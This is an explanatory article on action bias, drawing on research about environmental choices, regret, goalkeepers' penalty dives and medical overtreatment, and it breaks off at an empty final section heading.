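# Action bias: the preference for doing something when waiting would be better

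## Action bias, omission bias and the surveys of environmental choices

Action bias is the tendency to act when waiting or doing nothing has an equal or better expected result. Researchers have looked for it among goalkeepers facing penalty kicks, doctors deciding whether to treat, and ordinary people answering survey questions. In an early and much-cited paper, *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) grant that people have a "penchant for action", often for good reasons. The bias arises when people carry that habit over to situations where the reasons no longer apply.

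Action bias contrasts with an older finding, omission bias, in which people often prefer harm caused by not acting to equal or smaller harm caused by acting. Both tendencies seem to be real, so a good deal of the research is about when each one prevails.

### Good reasons, incentives and the bias itself

Suppose an engineer at a water company detects a suspicious noise from a buried main. Digging it up now costs $100,000, whether or not there is a leak. The engineer could instead spend $5,000 to monitor the pipe with sensors for a month, then dig only if they confirm a leak, which has a 30% chance. The delay also risks damage, averaging $10,000. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $5,000 + $30,000 + $10,000 = $45,000, and the value of waiting (the gain from deciding later with more information, minus the harm in the meantime) is $55,000. If the expected damage were $70,000, waiting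 would cost $105,000 and the engineer should dig now.

An engineer who digs in the original case has taken a bad gamble, even if there turns out to be a leak.

Perhaps the engineer knew something an onlooker didn't, such as that a hospital was on the same main, and digging really was the better choice. Or perhaps the engineer had an incentive to dig, because the company praises crews who turn up with machinery and blames whoever was on duty when a pipe bursts. Responding to that incentive can be rational for the engineer even while the company loses money. Digging is action bias only if neither explanation holds and the engineer preferred it to waiting because it was *doing something*.

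The main difficulty with the evidence on action bias is that an observer cannot tell from an action whether someone took it because it would help, to get credit, or out of a preference for acting. This is why so much of the early work used invented scenarios, in which the experimenter controls what acting achieves and who gets the credit. Patt and Zeckhauser set aside "agency considerations", the rewards and blame that come from deciding on other people's behalf, such as voters rewarding visible action. They argue that a preference for action remains even without these incentives.

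### Paul, George and omission bias

In 1982, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a scenario about two investors and asked which of them would feel more regret. Paul owned shares in company A, considered switching to company B during the year, and decided against it. George owned shares in company B and switched to A. Both later learned that they would have been $1,200 better off with B.

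A large majority of participants said George would feel more regret, as Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) recount in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*. The two men have the same shares and missed out on the same money, and the only difference is that George acted.

This is a finding about regret, and psychologists call it the "action effect", a confusing name here because it means that people regret *actions* more. Omission bias in the narrower sense concerns moral judgement and choice. People blame someone who causes harm by acting more than someone who lets the same harm happen, and when the choice is theirs, they tend to let it happen. The two are connected because, if George's position feels worse than Paul's, anyone who foresees that feeling has a motive not to act. The action effect also applies mostly to recent regrets. When people look back over their whole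 lives, they more often name things they failed to do, a pattern that Richardson and Gilovich (2023) revisit in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average omission bias of g = 0.45, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation between how people treat harmful acts and harmful omissions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the effect could be slight or large. Some of their tests also hinted at publication bias, which means the true figure may be lower. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. Since action bias is a claim about decisions, the omission bias opposing it looks weaker than the literature on moral blame might suggest.

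### How one theory predicts both biases

Kahneman and his colleague Dale Miller offered an explanation for George's regret in 1986, under the name of norm theory. It goes roughly like this:

1. After a bad result, people imagine how things might have gone otherwise.
2. They find it easier to undo something unusual, by putting the usual thing in its place, than to undo something usual.
3. The more easily a better alternative comes to mind, the worse the result feels.
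4. So a bad result feels worse when it follows unusual behaviour.

None of these steps is specific to acting. Omission bias follows if we also assume that leaving things alone is usually normal. Most shareholders hold their shares most of the time. George is an exception, so his better alternative is easy to picture, and a person who anticipates regret like George's will hold too.

If everyone instead expects a response, doing nothing is the exception, and it becomes the choice people regret. Someone who anticipates that regret will act, even if the available action is no better than waiting. The same four steps thus lead to action bias.

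The fourth step has held up well on its own. In *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, Kutscher and Feldman repeated three classic experiments that contrast exceptional with routine behaviour, and found the effect again. Their study was preregistered and had 684 participants.

Regret is unpleasant, so avoiding it may be a good reason to act when people are deciding only about their own affairs. But the engineer who digs to avoid a bad night's sleep is spending $55,000 of the company's money to do so. Regret in this theory also depends on what is usual, which may not be what works.

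Zeelenberg and colleagues tested the reversal with football coaches. In their first experiment, 165 students at Leiden University read about two coaches, Steenland and Straathof. In one version, both teams have just lost 4–0. Steenland "decides to do something" and fields three new players, while Straathof leaves his team unchanged. Both then lose 3–0. In a second version, both teams have won their previous match 4–0, and a third version omits the previous match. The students said which coach would feel more regret.

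With no previous match, 41 of 55 students thought that Steenland, who made changes, would feel worse. After a win, 50 of 55 thought so. After a loss, only 18 of 55 did, and the majority thought that Straathof would feel worse for having done nothing. Two later experiments repeated the comparison. The percentages below pool all three experiments (130 people in each row), and the ratings, from 1 to 7, come from the 75 students in the second.

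| Previous match | Chose the coach who made changes as more regretful | Responsibility: made changes / no changes | Regret: made changes / no changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 4.6 / 2.9 | 5.2 / 3.3 |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 4.0 / 4.0 | 4.9 / 4.0 |
| Lost | 31% | 3.2 / 5.2 | 2.9 / 4.8 |

Zeelenberg and colleagues think people regret results that follow abnormal behaviour because they feel responsible for them. Their statistics support this explanation of why regret differs between the conditions. It fits the middle row less well, because there the students held the two coaches equally responsible but still leaned towards attributing more regret to the one who made changes. So responsibility probably doesn't fully explain the case of Paul and George.

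Another experiment, with 100 students at Tilburg, varied the opponent that had beaten the teams. After a defeat by another amateur side, 38 of 50 students thought the coach who changed nothing would feel more regret. After a defeat by professionals, the split was 27 to 23, which is no different from chance. An amateur team learns little from losing to professionals, so people don't expect the coach to respond.

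These experiments show that the normal course can switch from inaction to action, and that when it does, inaction becomes the more regretted choice. They are not direct evidence of action bias, because losing 4–0 to an equal opponent is a decent reason to change the team. The students' judgments sensibly depended on whether the defeat carried any information.

Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, cite a successful replication of the coach result and add experiments that come closer to testing for a bias in choice. Participants played a vice president deciding whether to continue a radar-scrambling project that had used up $5 million of its $10 million budget when a competitor launched a better product. Half of them had to act to continue the project, by authorising the next budget, and it would close if they did nothing. For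 the other half, the money was already in place, and they had to act to stop the project.

In the first experiment, with 82 Hong Kong students, willingness to continue averaged 57 out of 100 when continuing was the action and 40 when stopping was. Across four experiments the difference was d = 0.37 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.53), though the second experiment's result was not significant on its own. The commercial facts barely differ between the two versions, so they can hardly justify leaning towards continuing in one and towards stopping in the other. A preference for the default would produce the opposite pattern. After bad news, people seem to favour whichever option looks like doing something.

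### Flipping a switch for no reason

People feel pressure to act when a team is losing or a project is failing. In *Are actions better than inactions?*, Sunderrajan and Albarracín (2021) ran four preregistered experiments to test whether people prefer action even when there is nothing to respond to. The acts they studied were about as neutral as possible.

In the first study, 465 US residents imagined either flipping or not flipping a switch, and rated the behaviour from 1 (completely negative) to 7 (completely positive). With no other information, flipping scored 5.40 and not flipping 4.34. Other participants were told what the behaviour led to. When it saved energy by leaving an empty room dark, the gap was smaller, with flipping at 6.40 and not flipping at 5.82. When it wasted energy, the scores were almost the same (3.13 and 3.19). People given no information had probably assumed that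 flipping the switch had a good result and that not flipping it had a worse one.

In the second experiment, 369 students also rated pressing a button higher than not pressing it, 4.71 against 3.82. This preference disappeared when the text described the behaviour as purposeless. The third experiment used 990 people from a nationally representative US panel. With no added detail, they again rated flipping the switch higher than not flipping it, 5.31 against 3.68. Information about results affected the ratings more than information about intentions did.

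People who flip a light switch usually want the light on or off, so it seems fairly sensible to guess that an unexplained flip has a purpose and to rate it a little higher for that reason. The guess becomes a bias when people still make it in a case where the act has no purpose, which is the carrying-over that Patt and Zeckhauser describe. Ratings of an unexplained switch can't be used to distinguish the sensible guess from the bias.

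In the fourth experiment, 141 participants chose between two versions of a short task: an active one, in which they would select a specified button on each prompt, and one in which they would check whether the button was already selected. Sunderrajan and Albarracín report that "just over 75%" chose the active version, though their test statistic (a chi-square of 61.34) corresponds to 117 of the 141, or 83%. Those who chose the active version did not enjoy it reliably more than the others enjoyed checking (2.99 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). However, each person rated only the task they had picked, so the ratings don't show how much those who chose the active version would have enjoyed checking.

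Checking a button is also not quite doing nothing, and it may just have sounded like the duller task. Pressing had no downside for the participants, so this is at most a preference between two equally good options, the mildest case that the definition of action bias covers.

### Improving one site or saving another

In the surveys in Patt and Zeckhauser's 2000 paper, respondents could help one of two environmental sites. Helping one would improve it, and helping the other would stop it from getting worse. Respondents chose the improvement, even though the framing made it arbitrary which site would be improved and which preserved.

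A hypothetical pair of lakes shows why this is surprising. North Lake has a water quality of 50 out of 100 and will stay there unless somebody cleans it up to 60. South Lake is at 60 and will fall to 50 unless somebody protects it. There is money for only one project. Whichever lake gets the money will end up at 60 and the other at 50, so if the lakes are otherwise alike, the two choices are equally good.

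Loss aversion, a standard finding of behavioural economics, should if anything lead respondents to choose South, because people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Patt and Zeckhauser's chapter *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment* (2002) reports that people demand two to five times as much money to accept a decline in environmental quality as they would pay for the matching improvement. At the low end of that range, each lost point counts double, so cleaning North brings a gain of 10 and a loss that feels like 20, for a total of −10. Protecting South leaves both lakes as they are, for a total of 0. A respondent who still picks North must be getting some other benefit from it, worth more than 10 points.

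Patt and Zeckhauser suggest that people like to affect outcomes when there are gains to reap. Cleaning up North produces a change that somebody can take credit for, if only privately, while protecting South produces a lake that looks the same as last year. In later work on "bright lines", they argue that people judge performance by whether it crosses a salient line, such as an emissions standard, and overvalue moves that cross it compared with equally important moves on either side. This suggests a second factor, since an improvement may carry a site over such a line, while preservation keeps it where it was.

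They also observed what they call *strong* action bias, where people choose a gain even though they must impose a loss to get it. In the lakes example, this would be like cleaning North by piping its pollution into South. The decision-maker would then cause South's decline, whereas before they only failed to prevent it. Omission bias should be most likely to stop people from acting in this situation, but some acted anyway.

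Patt and Zeckhauser relate this to "omission bias for losses", which suggests that people like to cause gains and dislike causing losses. That can't be the complete rule, because both football coaches end up losing, and after an earlier defeat people still expect the one who did nothing to feel worse. A theory of when action bias outweighs omission bias would need to include both whether the result is a gain or a loss and whether the situation already called for a response.

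How much weight can these surveys bear? In one respect hypothetical choices are ideal. No respondent gets re-elected for cleaning up a lake that doesn't exist, so incentives to act largely drop out. But answers about the environment are notoriously unstable, and Patt and Zeckhauser's 2002 chapter is frank about it. In one phone survey, people offered about the same amount to save the fish in a single Ontario lake as in all the lakes of the province. In another study, most of 92 subjects preferred cleaner air to a new computer when they had to choose, and most put a higher price on the computer when they had to name one. A stated preference can reflect a "warm glow" more than a considered trade-off, and people who rarely face such choices get no feedback that would correct them. (Direct choices, like the one between two sites, do seem less prone to some of these problems than questions about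 money.)

The surveys also can't show what respondents assumed. Someone who suspected that South Lake would keep declining whatever anybody did had a good reason to pick North. So the surveys are reasonable evidence that the preference exists even without incentives, but they can't establish how often it drives real environmental decisions or how much harm it does.

### What counts as doing nothing

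So far it has been clear which option was the action, but outside the laboratory it often isn't, and status quo bias gets mixed in with the other two tendencies. Status quo bias is a preference for the present state or an earlier choice because it is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, describe the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". In the share story, doing nothing preserves the status quo because Paul keeps what he had, whereas a lake that is already deteriorating will continue to change if nobody acts.

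Patt and Zeckhauser argue that real environmental problems rarely have an unambiguous status quo, and that advocates exploit this. In 1993 the Stowe Mountain Resort in Vermont applied to install lights for night skiing on Mount Mansfield. Opponents said the lights would spoil the region's rural character. The resort's advocates persuaded the state to allow a one-year experiment without a permanent permit. Night skiing was a commercial failure that year, but most people got used to the lights. By the end of the season most of the opposition had faded, and the state let the lights stay. Within a year the lights had become the status quo, and removing them would have been the intervention.

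Climate policy has the same ambiguity on a much larger scale. Economists usually take as their baseline a future with no new limits on carbon emissions, which makes regulation the departure and its economic effects the costs. Patt and Zeckhauser point out that one could equally define the status quo as today's economic output together with today's climate. Failing to regulate would then be the larger departure. Because people tend to prefer keeping things as they are, Patt and Zeckhauser expect the economists' baseline to weaken support for cutting emissions and the alternative to make it much stronger.

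On that second baseline, omission bias and status quo bias lead to opposite policies. A person who dislikes causing harm by acting will leave emissions alone, while a person attached to the present climate will want to cut them. That baseline also means that diagnosing action bias in a climate law requires comparing the law's expected results with those of waiting, including any change in the climate in the meantime, rather than just observing that the law does something.

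## Goalkeepers and penalty kicks

Unlike the participants in these surveys and experiments, professional goalkeepers have a lot to lose by choosing badly, and they get plenty of practice. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007) reported in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* that goalkeepers nearly always dive for penalties, even though they would save more by standing still.

In a penalty kick, the kicker shoots from 11 metres with only the goalkeeper in the way. A hard shot reaches the goal in less than half a second, so a keeper who waits to see where it is going will usually be too late. The keeper therefore has to choose, at about the same moment as the kicker, whether to dive left, dive right or stay in the centre, which is the closest option to doing nothing.

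### What the keepers did

Bar-Eli and colleagues searched television archives for matches in top leagues and championships and found 311 penalties. Three judges independently watched each one. They used a diagram that divided the goal into nine cells to mark where the ball went, and recorded which way the keeper dived, if at all, and whether he saved the shot. If two judges chose the same cell and the third chose a neighbouring one, the researchers used the majority's choice. They dropped 7 kicks on which the judges disagreed more than that and 18 that hit the frame or missed the goal, which left 286.

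The table gives the number of saves out of the number of kicks, with left and right from the keeper's point of view.

| Direction of kick | Keeper dived left | Keeper stayed | Keeper dived right | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 16 of 54 (29.6%) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 37 | 16 of 92 (17.4%) |
| Centre | 4 of 41 (9.8%) | 6 of 10 (60.0%) | 1 of 31 (3.2%) | 11 of 82 (13.4%) |
| Right | 0 of 46 | 0 of 7 | 15 of 59 (25.4%) | 15 of 112 (13.4%) |
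| All | 20 of 141 (14.2%) | 6 of 18 (33.3%) | 16 of 127 (12.6%) | 42 of 286 (14.7%) |

Keepers stayed in the centre only 6.3% of the time, but when they did, they saved a third of the penalties. They saved 14.2% when they dived left and 12.6% when they dived right. The difference between staying and diving was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

Bar-Eli and colleagues use norm theory to explain why goalkeepers dive. Diving is the normal behaviour, so a keeper who dives the wrong way can put the goal down to bad luck, while one who concedes standing still seems not to have tried.

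Researchers surveyed 32 of the top professional keepers in Israel, and 25 of them regarded diving as more normal than staying in the centre. The keepers also rated, from 1 to 10, how bad they would feel about conceding in an important match after diving left, diving right or staying. Fifteen gave the maximum of 10 every time, and two more gave the same lower score every time. Of the other 15, 11 would feel worse after staying and 4 would feel worse after diving. If keepers were equally likely to lean either way, at least 11 of 15 would feel worse after staying about 6% of the time.

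This is weak support. More than half the keepers reported no difference, though a scale that stops at 10 may have hidden one. The survey also had no question about why conceding after staying would feel worse. The reason might be private regret, or it might be the prospect of facing the coach and the newspapers, which is an incentive to act.

### Would staying really save more?

The 33.3% save rate for keepers who stayed in the middle comes from just 18 penalties, 10 of which went down the middle. Only 28.7% of all kicks went there, so keepers who chose at random when to stay would have faced about five. The probability of facing at least ten by chance is less than 2%.

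Some of these keepers may have stayed because they read the kicker's run-up. Bar-Eli and colleagues find that their data fit best if keepers correctly read about 9% of kicks and guess the rest. A keeper who stays only with good reason to expect a central kick will save a larger share of shots than one who stays every time, so 33.3% is too high an estimate of the save rate from always staying.

A fairer comparison takes the overall share of kicks in each direction and multiplies it by the save rate for that pairing of kick and dive. The 2007 paper doesn't make this calculation, but its tables contain everything needed:

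- Always staying: 28.7% × 60.0% = 17.2% saved.
- Always diving left: 32.2% × 29.6% + 28.7% × 9.8% = 12.3% saved.
- Always diving right: 39.2% × 25.4% + 28.7% × 3.2% = 10.9% saved.

These figures assume that the direction of the kick doesn't depend on what the keeper does. Staying still has the highest save rate, but its lead over diving left has shrunk from 19 percentage points to 5. That lead also depends heavily on the 60% save rate, which comes from only 10 kicks. If the keepers had saved four of those kicks instead of six, always staying still would have saved 11.5%, less than always diving left.

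### Why a keeper can't always stay

Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge that always staying in the centre would soon stop working for a keeper. Kickers would notice and aim for the sides, and in their data keepers who stayed in the centre saved none of the eight shots that went to the sides. A keeper who never stayed would encourage kickers to shoot at the centre, so both players need to be somewhat unpredictable.

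Game theorists look for a mixed-strategy equilibrium in such situations, where both players randomise and neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. In *Do soccer players play the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium?*, Azar and Bar-Eli (2009) calculated this equilibrium for the same 286 kicks.

Suppose the keeper dives left with probability L, stays with probability S and dives right with probability R. The save rates in the table then give the chance of a save for each kind of kick:

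- Kick to the left: 0.296L
- Kick to the centre: 0.098L + 0.600S + 0.032R
- Kick to the right: 0.254R

If one of these save probabilities were lower than the others, kickers would prefer that direction, so the keeper's equilibrium strategy makes all three equal. Since L, S and R must add up to 1, the only solution has the keeper staying 11.0% of the time and saving about 12.2% of shots wherever they go. By the same reasoning, the kicker's strategy must make the keeper's three options equally good.

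| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keepers, equilibrium | 41.1% | 11.0% | 47.9% |
| Keepers, observed | 49.3% | 6.3% | 44.4% |
| Kickers, equilibrium | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |
| Kickers, observed | 32.2% | 28.7% | 39.2% |

Keepers stayed in the centre 18 times, when they should have done so 31 or 32 times. Kickers aimed there more often than the equilibrium requires, which makes sense if keepers were leaving it open.

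The keepers' mistake, if it is one, is tiny. Against these kickers, staying 11.0% of the time instead of 6.3% would have raised their save rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, or one extra save in roughly 380 shots on target. Keepers could not learn to correct such a small error from personal experience, because hardly any will face that many shots. Berger and Hammer (2007), in *Links oder rechts; das ist hier die Frage*, collected every penalty from twelve seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top division, and none of the keepers they analysed individually had faced as many as 50.

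Staying so rarely may not even be an error. The 11.0% figure depends on the same ten central kicks. In an earlier game-theoretic study, Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose assumed that a keeper who stays will stop every central shot. A keeper who reliably stops central shots doesn't need to stay often to deter them, so raising the save rate from 60% to 100% lowers the equilibrium stay rate to about 6.9%, close to the observed 6.3%. With a save rate of 40%, the equilibrium stay rate would rise to nearly 16%.

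Azar and Bar-Eli conclude that the equilibrium describes the players' behavior fairly well. Its predictions for the nine combinations of kick and dive differed from the actual counts by a total of 75 kicks, compared with 116 for the best alternative theory they tested.

### The objection from the Bundesliga

Others denied that keepers have an action bias at all. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009), a comment on the goalkeeper paper, calls it a "crucial mistake" to treat a contest between two players as a "parametric decision". Such a decision is made against fixed odds, like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The comment's analysis, which includes 1,043 Bundesliga penalties, finds keepers "astoundingly close to their optimal choices". On this view, diving is a rule of thumb that helps them save penalties.

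Azar and Bar-Eli address the conflict in a footnote. They point out that the 2007 paper took kickers' actual behaviour as given and didn't examine what would happen if both sides played their equilibrium strategies. They also suggest that the bias may exist but be small.

If kickers aim at the centre too often, a keeper can benefit from staying there until they adjust, so the fact that they would eventually adjust does not justify diving in the meantime. But this argument depends on where kickers aim, and in Berger and Hammer's data only 14.5% of the 1,043 kicks went to the centre, about half the share in the 2007 sample. Keepers stayed in the centre for 17 kicks (1.6%) and conceded 14 goals (82.4%). They conceded 73.1% of the time when they dived towards the side that is harder for the kicker, and 77.5% when they dived towards the easier side. These figures count shots that missed the goal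 as failures for the kicker.

Seventeen stays are too few to settle much, but we can still estimate the best case for staying. A Bundesliga keeper who always stayed and stopped every central kick would prevent goals from 14.5% of penalties. Kickers who shot to the side away from a diving keeper still failed about 6% of the time, so misses might add 5 points, for a total of about 20%. Keepers who dived prevented goals from 22.5% or 26.9% of penalties, depending on the side, so even in this best case, always staying would have been worse than diving. This calculation is one-sided, like those the 2007 paper relied on.

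It isn't clear why the two samples differ so much. The Bundesliga coders may have defined the centre more narrowly than the 2007 judges, who counted the whole middle column of their diagram. Whatever the reason, the finding that keepers should stay does not hold in the Bundesliga sample, which is more than three times as large.

Some of the evidence for optimal play does not test whether keepers dive too often. Berger and Hammer report that keepers' choices between left and right matched the predicted proportions exactly, 47.2% to 52.8%, but they left out the 17 stays and counted central kicks as kicks to the kicker's easier side. *Game Plan* (2020) revisits an earlier equilibrium analysis with 12,399 kicks and also starts from a game with two actions. A keeper could divide dives perfectly between those two sides and still dive when staying would be better. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed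 strategies in the field*, also found results consistent with equilibrium play, among junior players who faced the same opponents repeatedly.

### What keepers believe

A simpler possible explanation for why keepers stay too rarely is that they underestimate how many penalties go to the centre. Azar and Bar-Eli asked 21 of Israel's best goalkeepers where penalties go. The keepers marked ten shots by an excellent kicker on a photograph of the goal, then divided a season's 100 penalties among areas on a diagram. Averaged over the two methods, they put only 10.4% in the centre. In the 286 kicks, 28.7% went there.

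For someone with those beliefs, diving is clearly right. If the beliefs were correct, the save rates in the first table imply that always staying would save about 6% of penalties and diving about 13%. The keepers may have been wrong about the kickers (though less wrong about those in the Bundesliga), but a person who acts on a mistaken forecast doesn't necessarily have a preference for acting. Better statistics would correct the forecast but might not change such a preference.

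### Waiting before the dive

A keeper can hold back by staying in the centre, or by waiting for a clue about the kick and then diving late. Waiting gives the keeper more information but less time to reach the ball, so it resembles the water engineer's month of monitoring more than staying in the centre does.

Whether waiting is better probably depends on the keeper. In *Stop Guessing*, Bransen, Janssen and Davis (2025) present a framework for choosing a goalkeeper's policy at penalties. In their experiments, the best policy depended on what the keeper was physically able to do (his "action capacities"). They suggest that coaches use the framework to tailor advice to each keeper or to decide whether to bring on a different one for a shootout.

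A goalkeeper who can't cross the goal in time after waiting has good reason to guess and dive early. But an impatient keeper would also dive early, so the timing of a dive can't show whether the keeper was slow or impatient. Telling these apart would require knowing whether the keepers who dive early are the ones who benefit from it.

In *Optimal Strategies in the Penalty Kick Game in Soccer*, Santos modelled penalty kicks in which players can either wait for a signal or commit in advance. He compared the model with 1,083 kicks and concluded that the professionals' behaviour was not always optimal. A bias towards action could be one reason, but players can depart from a model for many others.

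### Kickers who want to look competent

Bar-Eli and colleagues found the bias especially striking because keepers have "huge incentives to make correct decisions". But a player's reputation depends on more than goals and saves, and recent work on kickers suggests that appearances matter even at this level.

*Do Behavioral Considerations Cloud Penalty-Kick Location Optimization in Professional Soccer?* (Uribe, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) analysed where players aimed 536 penalties in the Champions League and Europa League. Shots aimed high are hard to save but more likely to miss. The Guardian's *Where are penalties scored?* (2023), a heat map of 536 kicks from the same two competitions, shows that only 132 went high, although the top of the goal had the best scoring rate.

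The average penalty taker gave up one percentage point of scoring chance to cut the risk of missing the target by three points, according to the University of Stirling's *Stirling research on penalty kicks scores at global conference* (2025). A miss and a save are equally bad for the team, but a miss looks worse for the player because it doesn't even test the keeper. Carl Singleton, one of the researchers, thinks takers accept scoring fewer goals to avoid looking that bad.

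One percentage point of 536 kicks is about five goals, too few to show up in a simple count, so the result depends on the researchers' statistical model of how likely a shot is to go in from each location. The kickers' behavior also isn't action bias, since they kick the ball either way. Still, a keeper who stands and watches the ball go into the corner looks terrible. If kickers will sacrifice goals to look competent, keepers might well sacrifice saves for the same reason, and diving would then be a response to an incentive.

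### How much the goalkeepers prove

Goalkeepers rarely stay put for a penalty, even though they are experts with a lot at stake. There is some evidence that they feel worse about conceding a goal after staying than after diving. The evidence that action bias makes them save fewer penalties is much weaker. The advantage of staying in the original data depends on a handful of saves, the Bundesliga data suggest the opposite, and the shortfall from equilibrium is small enough to disappear under a reasonable change of assumption.

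Some keepers probably dive partly because they find it hard to stand still. To show that this is a bias, researchers would have to find keepers who know how often kickers aim down the middle and who still dive too often when nobody will blame them for staying. Training sessions might be a better place to look for this than televised matches.

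## Doctors, patients and the choice to wait

Medical researchers can randomly assign willing patients to have treatment now or wait, whereas no football league would order a random half of its goalkeepers to stand still. Medicine is therefore a good place to study what people lose by waiting, which could not be determined from the penalty data.

Doctors usually call action bias *commission bias*, the tendency to favor tests and treatment over observation. It is one possible cause of overtreatment, meaning treatment whose expected harm to the patient outweighs its expected benefit. Doctors can hold back in two main ways. In watchful waiting, they leave a disease alone unless it starts to cause trouble. In active surveillance, they test the patient on a schedule and agree in advance which findings would lead to treatment.

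Medical Xpress (2016) reported that most men with localised, low-risk prostate cancer chose surgery or radiation, although such men are more likely to die of something else. That rate suggests overtreatment, but it doesn't prove a bias. *What Is Unnecessary Surgery?* proposes that an operation is necessary if a "fully informed consumer", with the doctor's knowledge and the patient's own preferences, would choose it. Two fully informed men with identical tumours could still choose differently, because one dreads the cancer spreading and the other dreads incontinence. Some patients also value knowing that they tried everything, according to *Requests for futile treatments*, a study of Dutch physicians. The treatment rate alone doesn't distinguish these patients from those who couldn't bear to wait.

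### Choosing the more dangerous option

Experimenters get around this by asking people about a hypothetical cancer with risks the experimenters set. In *Cure me even if it kills me* (2005), Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel questioned 112 prospective jurors at a Philadelphia courthouse and 218 visitors to Detroit's airport. Each imagined having cancer and decided whether to accept a treatment, which was medication for some and surgery for others. The treatment raised the overall chance of survival in some versions and lowered it in others.

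*Context Matters* (Lacey, Lacey and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test in which 1,055 people chose between surgery and watchful waiting. The table shows how many people chose treatment in each study.

| Treatment on offer | When treatment was safer | When treatment was more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Medication (2005) | 73% | 38% |
| Surgery (2005) | 90% | 65% |
| Surgery (2023) | 71% | 58% |

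In both studies, most people offered surgery accepted it even when it made them more likely to die. No surgeon stood to earn a fee and no patient could sue, so incentives to act can't explain the result.

A preference for acting can't explain all of these results either. Taking medication is also an action, yet 62% of people refused it when it was harmful. Perhaps surgery appeals because it takes the cancer out of the body. People also made the opposite mistake, with 27% turning down medication that would have helped them and 29% in the later study declining the safer surgery. Some participants probably misread the numbers or didn't believe them.

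In the 2023 study, reversing which option was safer changed the share choosing surgery by only 13 percentage points, so many people apparently didn't base their choice on the stated risks. They may have been relying on a rule that cancer needs an operation. That rule is often good advice, but people who apply it even when the stated risks contradict it are doing what Patt and Zeckhauser describe, carrying a rule over to a situation where it doesn't fit.

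Inattention doesn't fully explain the bias, though. Lacey and colleagues also measured how closely each person's emotional reactions follow probabilities. People who scored high on this measure were more likely to choose surgery when it was safer, but no more likely to wait when waiting was safer.

Preferences for treatment are weaker in some other studies. In *Predicting prostate cancer treatment choices*, López-Pérez, Barnes and colleagues (2017) presented the options to 279 men over 50 who had never had the disease. Active surveillance was the most popular choice, and men who were better with numbers were more likely to pick it. In *Risk of Cancer Recurrence Exerts the Strongest Influence on Choice*, an experiment on low-risk thyroid cancer, patients compared the risks and experiences of each treatment without seeing its name. About 49% preferred the features of active surveillance to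 those of removing all or half of the thyroid, although few patients choose surveillance in practice. Some of the resistance to waiting may therefore come from the name "active surveillance", or from what doctors offer.

Not everybody leans towards treatment. Chiu, Hoxha and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Maximizing Preferences and Beliefs About Cancer Among US Adults*, asked 1,131 people what they prefer when the need for medical action is unclear. About a quarter (25.4%) leaned or strongly leaned towards acting, not counting those who leaned only "somewhat" that way. The quarter with the stronger preference were more likely than everyone else to overestimate how common cancer is (19.2% against 13.0%), which suggests that mistaken beliefs explain part of the preference.

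### Tonsils and ear tubes

The best-known evidence about doctors comes from a 1934 study of 1,000 eleven-year-olds in New York City, described in Time's *Doctor, Spare the Scalpel*. About 61% of the children had already had their tonsils removed. A panel of doctors examined the rest and recommended surgery for nearly half. A second panel examined the children the first had judged not to need surgery, and recommended it for nearly half of them. After a third panel examined those who remained, only 65 children had neither had their tonsils removed nor been recommended for surgery.

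Three panels reduced the group from about 390 children to 65, so each must have selected about 45% of the children it saw, on average. Safer Healthcare Ireland (2011), a blog drawing on a book by John Wennberg, puts the second panel's share at 40%. If the doctors had reliably spotted diseased tonsils, the first panel would have selected most of the bad cases and the second would have found far fewer. The doctors may instead have expected nearly half of any group of children to need the operation, and looked for the most likely candidates.

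The study is strong evidence that the doctors' judgements were unreliable, but weaker evidence of a bias towards action. It sought another opinion only for the children whom doctors had judged not to need surgery. A new panel might have cleared half of the children selected for surgery, but the study didn't test this. When doctors disagree this much, reviewing only the decisions against surgery will increase the number of recommended operations, even if the doctors have no bias towards action.

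The doctors also believed that the operation helped. Harry Bakwin, the paediatrician behind Time's article, thought most tonsillectomies were useless and linked them to about 80 deaths a year from anaesthetic overdoses. If he was right, there was a great deal of overtreatment, but much of it could have happened because doctors overestimated the operation's benefits, much as the goalkeepers underestimated how many penalties go to the centre.

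Ayanian and Berwick designed a fairer test in *Do physicians have a bias toward action?* (1991). They wrote cases about three common paediatric decisions: whether to insert ear tubes, order an X-ray or refer a child to the emergency room. One group of doctors rated how likely they were to act in each case. Other doctors then received only the cases in which the first group had been least likely to act.

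The new doctors were more willing to insert ear tubes than the first group (p = 0.004). They also tended to order more X-rays, but that difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.076). Ayanian and Berwick report no such shift for emergency referrals.

Another group received the cases in which the original doctors had been *most* likely to act, and these doctors were neither more nor less likely to do so. They should have acted less if doctors simply pick the most serious-looking cases from whatever batch they get. They should also have acted less if the first ratings were partly noise, because unusually high ratings would tend to fall on a second look, just as unusually low ones would rise. The shift went only towards action, as expected from a bias. Still, the evidence is clear for only one of the three decisions, and the study could have missed a modest shift in the other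 direction.

More recent work on doctors has mostly measured how they differ. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, a systematic review, includes a survey of 1,769 general surgeons who judged the same conditions. Surgeons who disliked risk were less likely to recommend operating than those who sought it. A patient's treatment may depend on the surgeon's attitude to risk, though the comparison doesn't show which surgeons were right. The review also found three studies linking commission bias to patient harm. These links should be interpreted cautiously, because it is easier to call an operation biased after it has gone badly.

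### What waiting costs

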